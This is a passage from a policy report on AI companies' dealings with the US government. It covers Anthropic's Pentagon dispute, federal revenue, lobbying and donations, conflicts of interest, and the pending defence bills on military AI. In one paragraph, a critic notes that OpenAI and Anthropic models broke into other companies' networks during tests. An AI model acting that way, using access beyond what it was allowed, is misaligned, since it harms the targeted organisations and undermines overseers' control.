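| White House Accord | Set up controls, a team, an auditor and a board committee | No | The company's auditor and board | Not in the published terms |

The government is again getting early information about frontier models, some of it now from its own tests. The new threshold also makes more sense for hacking, because the NSA assesses a model's abilities directly, while Biden's order relied on the computing power used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

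But the coverage is narrower. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The accord addresses alignment and biological and chemical risks, but it leaves the checking to the companies. A developer that declines a review loses nothing except, perhaps, the administration's goodwill. The current system is therefore weakest with the developer that most needs checking, unless Commerce is willing to use export controls again.

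Biden's rules also restricted the government, most directly through a list of prohibited uses for national security agencies, which Trump withdrew three days after signing Executive Order 14409. Those restrictions have not returned in any form. The promises in the 2026 agreements cover only what developers do with their models, so they do not limit what the NSA may do with Mythos.

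## Federal revenue, lobbying and personal ties

Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That figure probably excludes much of the federal work Anthropic gets through other companies. The government can also help or hurt an AI company in other ways, some of which involve far more money than the contracts.

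### What a $200 million ceiling is worth

If the Pentagon paid Anthropic the full $200 million over two years, that would be $100 million a year. It initially obligated only about $2 million, or $1 million a year. The table compares both annual sums with Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a more recent figure. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from Cape Fear Advisors, cites a leaked audited statement for OpenAI's revenue.

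| Company and period | Revenue | Full ceiling ($100 million a year) | Initial obligation ($1 million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 2.2% | 0.02% |
| Anthropic, 12 months to September 2026 | $35 billion | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | 0.8% | 0.008% |

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion from July to September 2026. At that rate, it earns $200 million in about 26 hours and $2 million in 16 minutes.

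The agreement was a much larger share of Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it in July 2025 than when Hegseth threatened to exclude the company. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $2.5 billion for the first nine months of 2025, so $100 million a year would have been about 3% of Anthropic's sales. The day after the break, Fortune (2026) judged that losing the contract was not a huge blow to a company on track for at least $18 billion in revenue in 2026.

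The sum is an even smaller share of revenue for Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025. xAI differs because it belongs to SpaceX, which launches rockets for NASA and the Pentagon. Mint reports that SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with government agencies were critical to its business. A dispute over Grok could therefore put much more at risk than Grok's own contracts. Palantir depends on governments even more, getting about 53.7% of its 2025 revenue from them, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*.

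The federal AI market is also small by these companies' standards. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, less than $3 billion a year and about 8% of their potential value of $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9% of that potential value. The search would have missed contracts that include AI without mentioning it, and it counted the full value of contracts in which AI may be a small part.

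Future sales could be much larger. OpenAI says its current discount is open to a public workforce of about 23 million people, including state and local staff. If a quarter of them each generated $10 a month in usage charges, OpenAI would earn $690 million a year, or about 5% of its 2025 revenue. Anthropic expected its public sector business to grow to several billion dollars within five years. A company might accept unwelcome terms to protect sales like these, even if its present contracts are tiny.

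### Sales through other companies

Searching federal contract records for a company's name misses many of its sales. The Treasury Department, for example, placed an order worth up to $3.35 million for up to 3,000 ChatGPT licences, according to HigherGov's *NNG15SC71B-2032H325F00060*. The department reserved the order for small businesses, so it presumably bought the licences from a reseller.

Other sales are harder to trace because the government is buying another company's product. Figma, which makes design software, built AI features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies. Anthropic may earn money when officials use those features, even if no agency has bought Claude. In May 2026, Figma told investors that Anthropic's designation could harm Figma's government sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

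The largest gap in the federal revenue data is probably cloud sales. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, or about $2.16 billion, through Amazon and Google, which bill the customers and keep about 16 cents of each dollar, by Reuters' estimate. Anthropic has not published how much of this comes from federal users. If they accounted for 5%, that would be $108 million, more than twice the maximum possible from direct agency contracts that year ($46 million, or 1% of $4.6 billion). The two together would still be only 3.3% of revenue.

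Anthropic's own forecast is similar in scale. In March 2026, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that the company had expected more than half a billion dollars in annual recurring revenue from public sector customers that year. That would be about 3% of Fortune's $18 billion estimate. Neither calculation includes ordinary purchases by defence contractors, such as a missile maker that uses Claude to write its software. These contractors are private companies, but the Pentagon can influence what they buy.

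### What exclusion cost Anthropic

When Anthropic sued in March, three of its executives gave sworn statements about the damage. The following table, based on The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, separates the harm they said had already occurred from the harm they expected.

| Executive | Already happened | Expected |
|---|---|---|
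| Krishna Rao, finance | None listed | 2026 revenue down by "multiple billions of dollars"; loss of 50% to 100% of revenue from customers that depend on the Pentagon |
| Thiyagu Ramasamy, public sector | Harm to the company's reputation | Loss of more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts |
| Paul Smith, sales | One partner switched models for the Food and Drug Administration; one customer paused a $15 million contract; another cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million; talks worth about $180 million disrupted | Loss of more than $100 million in future sales from the partner that switched |

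The only definite reduction with a published amount is a financial technology customer's $5 million cut. Disrupted negotiations and paused contracts may still lead to revenue. Rao's estimate of several billion dollars also allowed for the possibility that customers would interpret Hegseth's ban very broadly and stop using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that defence contractors had begun reassessing their use of Claude, and that many were looking to end it. She did not adopt the forecasts of large revenue losses as findings, describing the losses as something Anthropic "fears" if the restrictions stand in full. Because her March injunction had limited the restrictions' immediate effect, as she noted, the executives' worst case was never fully tested.

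Anthropic's sales grew throughout the dispute. Its annualised revenue, a projection from recent sales, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $19 billion by early March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). By mid-April it had passed $30 billion. Actual revenue for January to September was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025.

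Given this growth, exclusion did not cripple the company, but Anthropic may still have lost sales because of it. If it had lost $3 billion in sales over those nine months, its revenue would otherwise have been $36.2 billion, and few outsiders would have noticed the difference in a company growing that fast. Growth slowed to 45% between the second and third quarters, which thezvi attributes mainly to stronger competition and disappointing models.

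Some consumers evidently rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. When OpenAI announced its own agreement, ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295% from the previous day, and Claude downloads rose 51% over the same weekend, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. Anthropic's paid consumer subscriptions more than doubled in the first months of 2026. But uninstalls are normally low, so a large percentage increase may represent few people, and some of the new subscribers may have come for Claude's coding tools.

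Business customers contributed far more to Anthropic's total revenue than consumers did. The number of businesses spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled between February and April, to over 1,000. In 2025, all subscriptions brought in only $789 million of the company's $4.6 billion in revenue. Consumer goodwill may have offset the lost Pentagon contracts, but it does not explain tens of billions of dollars in growth.

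Before selling shares, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decided, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. On November 18 the company priced 980 million shares at $83, above its expected range of $70 to $78, and raised about $81 billion in the largest IPO on record. It ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The share price is a poor measure of what the dispute cost Anthropic because it reflects expectations about the whole AI industry.

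### What else the government can give or withhold

The Commerce Department's export order of June 2026 probably put more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than its Pentagon agreement could have brought in. Anthropic switched off its two newest models for about 18 days. Its reported growth implies that it was then earning roughly $127 million a day, or $2.3 billion over that period. If the two models accounted for a tenth of sales and customers did not switch to older versions, Anthropic would have lost about $230 million, more than the Pentagon agreement's maximum value. The actual loss is not public, and customers may well have switched. Fortune (2026) reported a warning that OpenAI might also hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

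Access to computing power may matter even more. Anthropic is committed to paying around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, or $45 billion a year if spread over ten years. If slow permits or a shortage of electricity delayed 1% of that capacity for a year, the company would lack computing power worth $450 million. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available. The order helps all the frontier companies, including those that buy their computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

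In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Such sales benefit Nvidia but strengthen the Chinese competitors of American AI developers. American developers may also need export licences to put advanced chips in their foreign data centres.

Trump has also offered the industry relief from state AI laws. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. A single national rule could save developers legal costs and spare them some safety duties. Companies disagree about how valuable such a rule would be, and Anthropic has supported some state safety laws that much of the industry opposed.

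The Energy Department offers access to scientists, data and supercomputers. In December 2025, it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to support the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in scientific research. These partnerships may bring a company little immediate revenue, but its staff can learn which scientific problems the models solve badly. The partnerships can also be vulnerable to politics. Two months after the announcement, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration ordered Anthropic to stop work.

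The government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for grants it had already promised. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026 and did not need that kind of help. A government stake in such a company would matter mainly for the control it might bring. According to Nolan, Anthropic listed possible nationalisation among its political risks.

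For a company of Anthropic's size, permission to sell its models and access to computing power are worth more than its federal contracts. But the government can't use all these tools equally well against one company. Relief from state laws benefits every developer, and so do faster permits unless officials single out a company. An export order or a supply chain designation can name one company, which makes it a more credible threat even if general policies are worth more money.

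### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies have been spending more to influence the government. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

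Anthropic and OpenAI spend less on lobbying than these larger companies. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI $1 million, a record for each, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly as much in those three months as the Pentagon had initially obligated to it. Most of this lobbying probably had little to do with Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, since the companies also lobby on matters such as regulation, energy and chip exports.

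Political donations have been much larger. The main publicly known ones are:

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 election | Elon Musk | Groups supporting Trump and other Republicans | More than $250 million |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, personally | Trump's inaugural fund | $1 million |
| January 2025 | Google | Trump's inaugural fund | $1 million |
| August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others | Leading the Future, a political action committee | More than $100 million committed at launch |
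| Second half of 2025 | Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | MAGA Inc., which supports Trump | $25 million |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |

Leading the Future supports candidates who want a light national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. Public First Action supports candidates from both parties who favour stronger AI safeguards. The two groups have therefore spent AI industry money against each other. A company's donation to either group is better evidence of what it wants from Congress than of an attempt to win a contract.

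Google also agreed in September 2025 to pay $22 million towards the ballroom Trump was planning at the White House, as part of a settlement of his lawsuit over the suspension of his YouTube account. Google did not admit wrongdoing. The payment helped fund a project the president cared about while Google was seeking government business, though it was not strictly a gift.

Amodei made the most direct accusation that political support affected the government's choice of suppliers. In an internal memo of February 27, he wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. He later apologised for the memo's tone. Brockman has defended his donation to MAGA Inc. as consistent with OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity.

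No public evidence shows that a donation won any company a contract. The timing fits Amodei's accusation, since OpenAI's president had given Trump's supporters $25 million and OpenAI reached its Pentagon agreement on the day Trump banned Anthropic. But the Pentagon and Anthropic had a documented disagreement over contract terms, and OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" term. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but she did not find that it had punished the company for failing to donate.

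### Investments, jobs and commissions

Musk's position was the most obvious conflict of interest. He helped direct federal cost-cutting until May 2025, and his company xAI received its Pentagon agreement in July. MeriTalk reported that lawmakers had warned that awards to his companies could be a conflict of interest because of his government work and his relationship with Trump. The White House had said in February 2025 that Musk would step aside from any matter in which he had a conflict, which left him to decide whether he had one. Former officials have said that xAI was added to the programme late, but nobody has shown that Musk asked for this.

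Katie Miller, who had worked with Musk's cost-cutting team, also left the administration in May 2025 to work for him. Her husband, Stephen Miller, is Trump's White House deputy chief of staff. Her hiring is not evidence that either of them took part in the award.

David Sacks helped shape the administration's AI policy while remaining a technology investor. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had hundreds of investments in companies with some connection to AI. The White House had granted him ethics waivers, which allow an official to work on matters that could affect his investments when the government judges those investments too small to influence his work. His spokesperson denied that he had a conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules. The investments and waivers show that Sacks could have benefited from policies he supported, but not that he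 supported them for that reason.

In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve to advise on modernisation. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former research chief. The other two came from Meta and Palantir. Three days later, the Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million agreement.

The Army said the new officers would not work on projects that could financially benefit their companies. The three-day interval is weak evidence of favouritism, because the Pentagon would have needed longer to negotiate the agreement, and its AI office made the award rather than the Army. But an executive barred from particular projects can still learn how the Army thinks about its needs, which OpenAI's competitors may not know.

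Former officials also work for the companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who had led the NSA and Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, according to GovCon Wire. OpenAI said it appointed him for his knowledge of cybersecurity. Sixteen months after he joined, Cyber Command signed its $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI. The command listed the award as competed, and there is no public evidence that Nakasone had any part in it. Caroline Zier, who used to work at the Pentagon, now leads OpenAI's work on limits for military AI. Her experience could help the company write limits that make sense to military users, but it may also make her more sympathetic to the Pentagon's view of what is workable.

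Anthropic also tried to build such connections. In mid-February 2026, it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. Two weeks later, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner at 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in the start-up Reflection, according to the website Live in the Future. The firm could profit if the Pentagon's approval of Reflection for classified networks makes the start-up more valuable, even if the Pentagon never pays Reflection anything.

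That is a real financial interest, but Warren's July question about contacts between Trump Jr. and Pentagon officials is not evidence that any occurred. The Pentagon does not appear to have answered her publicly, and Michael's general case for open models and several suppliers does not address those contacts. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to publish its selection criteria and a record of its contacts with the company's investors.

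## Do government contracts change what AI companies do?

Government contracts have changed the terms on which AI companies supply the military. The evidence that they changed the companies' models or convictions is much weaker. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all relaxed their rules on military use before the Pentagon awarded them its $200 million agreements, and they had several other reasons for doing so. Economists have found that government purchases can lead companies to invent more, but they studied very different companies. Many people on both sides of the argument think Congress should decide what the military may do with AI. In early December 2026, Congress was negotiating a defence bill that might set the first detailed limits.

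### The case that contracts draw companies in

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that the 2025 agreements show engineers "working in lockstep" with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The best evidence for her view is a clause in all four agreements that allowed the Pentagon to brief the companies on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The Pentagon therefore meant to influence what the companies built and released. The contracts cannot show whether it succeeded, because the government blacked out most of the later work.

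Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute is more worried about who judges the risks. She calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" when companies decide how dangerous their own products are in matters of life and death. She also doubts they are competent to do it, because OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other companies' networks during tests. Self-reporting has some value, though, since the public knows about those break-ins largely because the companies disclosed them.

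A direct test of influence would give the same 500 military requests to successive public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, along with 500 equally sensitive requests that don't interest the Pentagon. If a company's models refused fewer of the military requests after it signed its agreement, but refused the others as often as before, that would be much better evidence than contract language. Without such a test, most of the argument rests on when the companies changed their published rules.

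### When the companies changed their rules

| Company | Change | Date | Pentagon prototype agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses | January 2024 | June 2025, 17 months later |
| Anthropic | Let selected agencies use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence | June 2024 | July 2025, 13 months later |
| Meta | Allowed US defence agencies and contractors to use its Llama models | November 2024 | None |
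| Google | Dropped its pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or certain surveillance | February 2025 | July 2025, five months later |

The hope of winning a government contract can change what a company does before any award, and OpenAI's case points in that direction. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, named OpenAI as a partner in a cybersecurity competition in August 2023, five months before the company changed its policy. OpenAI said it wanted to make clear that such work was allowed, and it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. The company seems to have adjusted the rule to fit work it was already doing, which is a mild form of customer influence.

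Google had less need to change its rules to win business in general. It adopted the pledge in 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, and still won defence and intelligence work, including a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in December 2022. The Pentagon wasn't short of suppliers either. Trope quotes the head of its Silicon Valley office saying in 2019 that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project. But the pledge might have ruled out some of the "warfighting" prototypes in the 2025 agreements, so Google may have dropped it partly to compete for such work.

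Google cited international competition as its reason for dropping its pledge. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, made a blunter version of this argument in 2019, when he said that in a choice between the US and China it was "always the ethical decision" to work with the US government. Google kept its pledge for more than five years after that, so rivalry with China cannot be the whole explanation.

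By February 2025, however, language models had become useful to armies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already relaxed their rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model on January 20, the day Trump took office. Google relaxed its own rules about two weeks later, so the timing doesn't show whether it was responding to the Chinese model, the new president or its rivals.

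Meta is a useful comparison because it gives Llama away and received none of the four prototype agreements. It changed its rules days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model. Meta probably wanted to look patriotic, or to win goodwill from whoever won the presidential election that week, more than it wanted direct contract revenue.

Anthropic probably acted partly out of conviction. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Anthropic made exceptions for intelligence agencies and refused mass surveillance, as a company with that belief would. If it had cared only about contracts, it would have given up its two restrictions when Hegseth threatened to exclude it.

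The clearest evidence of influence comes from 2026, when the Pentagon made an explicit demand. In 2025 OpenAI still expected the Pentagon to follow its usage policies. Seven weeks after Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use", OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the starting point of its contract. xAI and Google accepted similar terms. The timing is consistent with the demand having caused the change, and no other explanation seems necessary. However, Anthropic refused the same demand, so the Pentagon could not make every company accept its conditions for doing business.

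### What economists have found

The closest research on AI companies and state customers comes from China. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compares the software output of facial-recognition companies before and after they won contracts with local police. Some contracts gave a company access to video from many surveillance cameras, while others gave it access to little. Companies whose contracts gave them more video went on to develop considerably more commercial software than the others.

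A good company wins more contracts and also writes more software, so comparing winners with losers would exaggerate the effect of winning. This design deals with that problem by comparing companies that had all won police contracts, where the main difference was the data. A companion study with Andrew Kao, *AI-tocracy* (2023), found that companies produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a facial-recognition contract than before it. It also found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, so demand for political control was helping to finance a commercial industry.

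The American evidence concerns older industries. Draca (2013), in *Reagan's Innovation Dividend?*, matched Pentagon contracts from 1966 to 2003 with the patents and research spending of publicly listed companies. He used shifts in the kinds of product the military was buying, mainly during the 1980s build-up, to separate the effect of contracts from the quality of the companies. A 10% increase in a company's defence contracts led to roughly 0.7% more patents and research spending. A company with $100 million in contracts and a $1 billion research budget would spend about $7 million more on research if its contracts grew by $10 million.

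That calculation should not be repeated for OpenAI or Anthropic, because Draca's estimate is an average for companies that already sold to the military, and it describes percentage changes. For a company with almost no defence sales, a $2 million obligation is an enormous percentage increase, but nobody would expect its research budget to rise accordingly.

The Chinese result carries over better in one respect, because the companies benefited from the data their government customers shared as well as the money they paid. The Pentagon's agreements also offered information, including test datasets and plans for future AI adoption. But a face-recognition company can use police video to improve almost everything it sells, while military planning questions would improve only a small part of a general chatbot. The Chinese companies also depended much more on state customers than Anthropic does,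 which gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts.

Both lines of research measure how much companies produce, not whether they become more willing to help with surveillance or weapons. They make it plausible that military demand would steer some of a frontier company's engineering, but they don't show whether it would also change the company's rules.

### The case for taking part

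AI companies argue that working with the military lets them add safeguards that would otherwise be missing. OpenAI told The Intercept that its tools support legitimate national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines we publicly announced". The argument depends on the Pentagon needing a particular company enough to accept its conditions.

According to Tillipman, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in March 2026 that he hoped having the best models would make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want". On this view, OpenAI can keep its safeguards only while its models are enough better than xAI's for the government to tolerate those safeguards.

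Working with the Pentagon gave OpenAI and Anthropic a chance to bargain, but it did not guarantee that the Pentagon would agree to their terms. Days after signing its contract, OpenAI obtained a limit on tracking Americans with purchased data. Tillipman attributes that change to a public backlash rather than to formal review, but the backlash could only have this effect because OpenAI had a contract to amend. Anthropic had been on classified networks longer than any other frontier company, and it still lost its place there when it insisted on two restrictions.

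A company that turns down contracts has even less say over how the Pentagon uses AI, but it can avoid helping with uses it objects to, and it loses nothing if the Pentagon later rewrites the terms. Whether taking part is worthwhile depends on how much difference the company's refusal would make. Refusing mostly protects its conscience and reputation if a competitor could supply the same capability the next week, but otherwise it might delay the use by months, as the slow replacement of Claude suggests.

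### Private control over public decisions

The Pentagon's supporters worry instead about suppliers' power over the government. Emil Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic", according to Lawfare, and said the Pentagon would not let a company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". The America First Policy Institute filed the only friend-of-the-court brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit. The institute's lawyer, Thayer, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or change a critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

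Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, accepts much of this in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, although he thinks the threat against Anthropic was extreme. He points out that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose which missions it could fly. The comparison works for surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was mainly moral. It works less well for autonomous weapons, because Amodei's main objection to them was that today's models are too unreliable, and an aircraft maker does tell its customer how fast and how high a plane can safely fly.

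Rozenshtein also asks readers to imagine that in 2029, under a different president, the administration uses Grok to process asylum claims and xAI refuses to support the work. Most people who sided with Anthropic would want that administration to be able to find another supplier. In both this case and Anthropic's, he says the company may refuse and the government may take its business elsewhere, but neither may force the other to work with it.

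Michael's standard, "what Congress has passed," also weakens the Pentagon's argument, perhaps more than he intended. Congress has neither banned autonomous weapons nor stopped the military from buying Americans' location records, so the standard leaves most of the decision to the officials who want to use the technology.

Voters also need to know what officials have agreed to in order to hold them accountable. A secret contract between a defence secretary and a chief executive gives the public little control, whichever of them has the final word.

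### Whether contracts should carry these rules

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the current system "regulation by contract". She objects that contracts bind only the companies that sign them and can be changed in private. She sees the main difference between the Anthropic and OpenAI approaches as who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI tied similar limits to existing law and policy, which the government interprets first and often alone.

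The administration is simplifying the government's ordinary purchasing rules, so more now depends on what each company negotiates. *Governance as a “Blocker”* adds that Hegseth's strategy gives officials more power to waive requirements, while retirements and job cuts leave fewer people to use it carefully. An overloaded contracting officer is more likely to accept standard wording than to work out what "intentionally" should mean in a surveillance clause.

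In an article for the Lieber Institute, Anke Allenhöfer argues that governments should rely more on procurement, because a legal review only establishes whether a weapon may be used. If a tender requires a targeting system to record why it suggested each target, bidders will build that feature in from the start. Adding it after a disputed strike would be slower and might be impossible.

Her argument is compatible with Tillipman's. Contracts are a good way to turn a settled rule into a technical requirement, but a poor way of deciding what the rule should be. It could be useful for the Pentagon to negotiate how long a supplier must keep targeting records. But the quality of a company's lawyers should not determine whether the Pentagon may use AI to track Americans with purchased phone data.

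Some contract terms spread beyond the parties to the contract. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* argued in March 2026 that the Pentagon's requirements could become de facto rules outside military systems, because the Pentagon is the government's biggest technology buyer. GSA's draft licence for civilian agencies fitted that prediction, but GSA withdrew it after suppliers objected, so the Pentagon's influence on other buyers was limited.

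Rozenshtein adds a practical argument for legislation. He wrote on February 20 that Anthropic's stance could not constrain the government, because officials would get AI without the restrictions from someone else. Within eight days, xAI and OpenAI had agreed to supply models for classified networks. A law would apply no matter which company supplied the model, and it would stay in force under the next president unless Congress repealed it.

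### What the defence bills would do

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year and often uses it to set policy as well as spending limits. The fiscal 2026 act requires a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models and guidelines for buying new ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The fiscal 2027 bills, H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate, would go further.

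| Subject | Senate committee's bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Commanders must be able to supervise and stop them, and understand the conditions in which they operate | The Pentagon must update Directive 3000.09, with rules on human responsibility and intervention |
| AI that helps choose targets | Sorted into two levels of risk, with more human judgment for the riskier level | Brought under the updated directive |
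| Testing | In realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts | Requirements left to the directive |
| Failures | A central record of malfunctions and near misses | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |

The Senate text would also prohibit the military from using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Nor could the military use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The last two prohibitions are close to the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop.

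The bill directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy as far as practicable. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of the text to a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Liang notes that the committee bill's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

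If the prohibitions became law, they would restrict what every "any lawful use" contract permits, without renegotiation. A ban on profiling people in the United States would probably outlaw the half a million profiles in the earlier example, which an office built from purchased location records. Google's and xAI's contracts would then no longer permit them. The law would also apply to any other supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching companies.

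The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. Its most significant change would extend the weapons directive to AI that supports or recommends decisions about force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive currently focuses on weapons, while language models like Claude have mostly helped people find targets. But the Pentagon would still write the rules, and a later secretary could weaken any detail Congress had not specified.

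### What the bills leave open

Neither bill specifies how much time a person needs to exercise judgment. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that a government version of Grok contributed to work on Maven that helped the military strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. Ten teams sharing the work around the clock would each have had just under half an hour per target. At that pace, a commander may not have time to find out whether a strike should be stopped, even with the power to stop it that the Senate text requires.

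In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The system has had years to improve since then, but the drop in snow shows why the tests have to include bad weather. Under the Senate bill, much of the testing would be done by the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds. If Congress passes a demanding standard, the office could have too few people to apply it.

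Several other senators introduced bills of their own in May and June. The most distinctive provisions are:

- Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act has the same three prohibitions as the Senate defence bill, but would let the secretary waive the one on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than trained people;
- Adam Schiff's HALO Act would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, and require tests with a realistic civilian presence;
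- Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would require audit records for uses with serious consequences, including surveillance inside the United States;
- Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and the Senate committee adopted substantial parts of it.

A proposed House amendment shows how much the wording matters. As submitted to the House Rules Committee, it would bar the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance "that would require a warrant". Buying location records requires no warrant, so the office with half a million profiles might be able to continue, even though the amendment sounds like Anthropic's restriction. The Senate's broader wording would do more to stop it, unless the final text adds an exception for purchased data.

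In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe proposes requiring the executive to get congressional approval before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Congress could then examine a particular system before officials came to depend on it. But approval would be slow, and Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, so the proposal would work only for a short list of uses.

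### Where the legislation stands

The House passed its bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version, which got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. They objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget, and the AI provisions played little part.

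By early December neither bill had become law. On December 3 Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the process for a package that would fund the government beyond December 11 and might also carry the defence bill (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, 2026). Democrats were still trying to add a ban on funding offensive operations against Iran. House Appropriations Committee chair Tom Cole told Jewish Insider that he would not support any restriction the president opposed (*Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding*, 2026).

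Thune expected to release the text within days. Negotiators could keep the Senate's prohibitions, choose the House's instruction to update the directive, or combine the two. If they keep only the House version, the Pentagon will still decide for itself how much human judgment an autonomous weapon needs, and its contracts with AI companies will remain one of the few ways anyone outside the government can ask for more.
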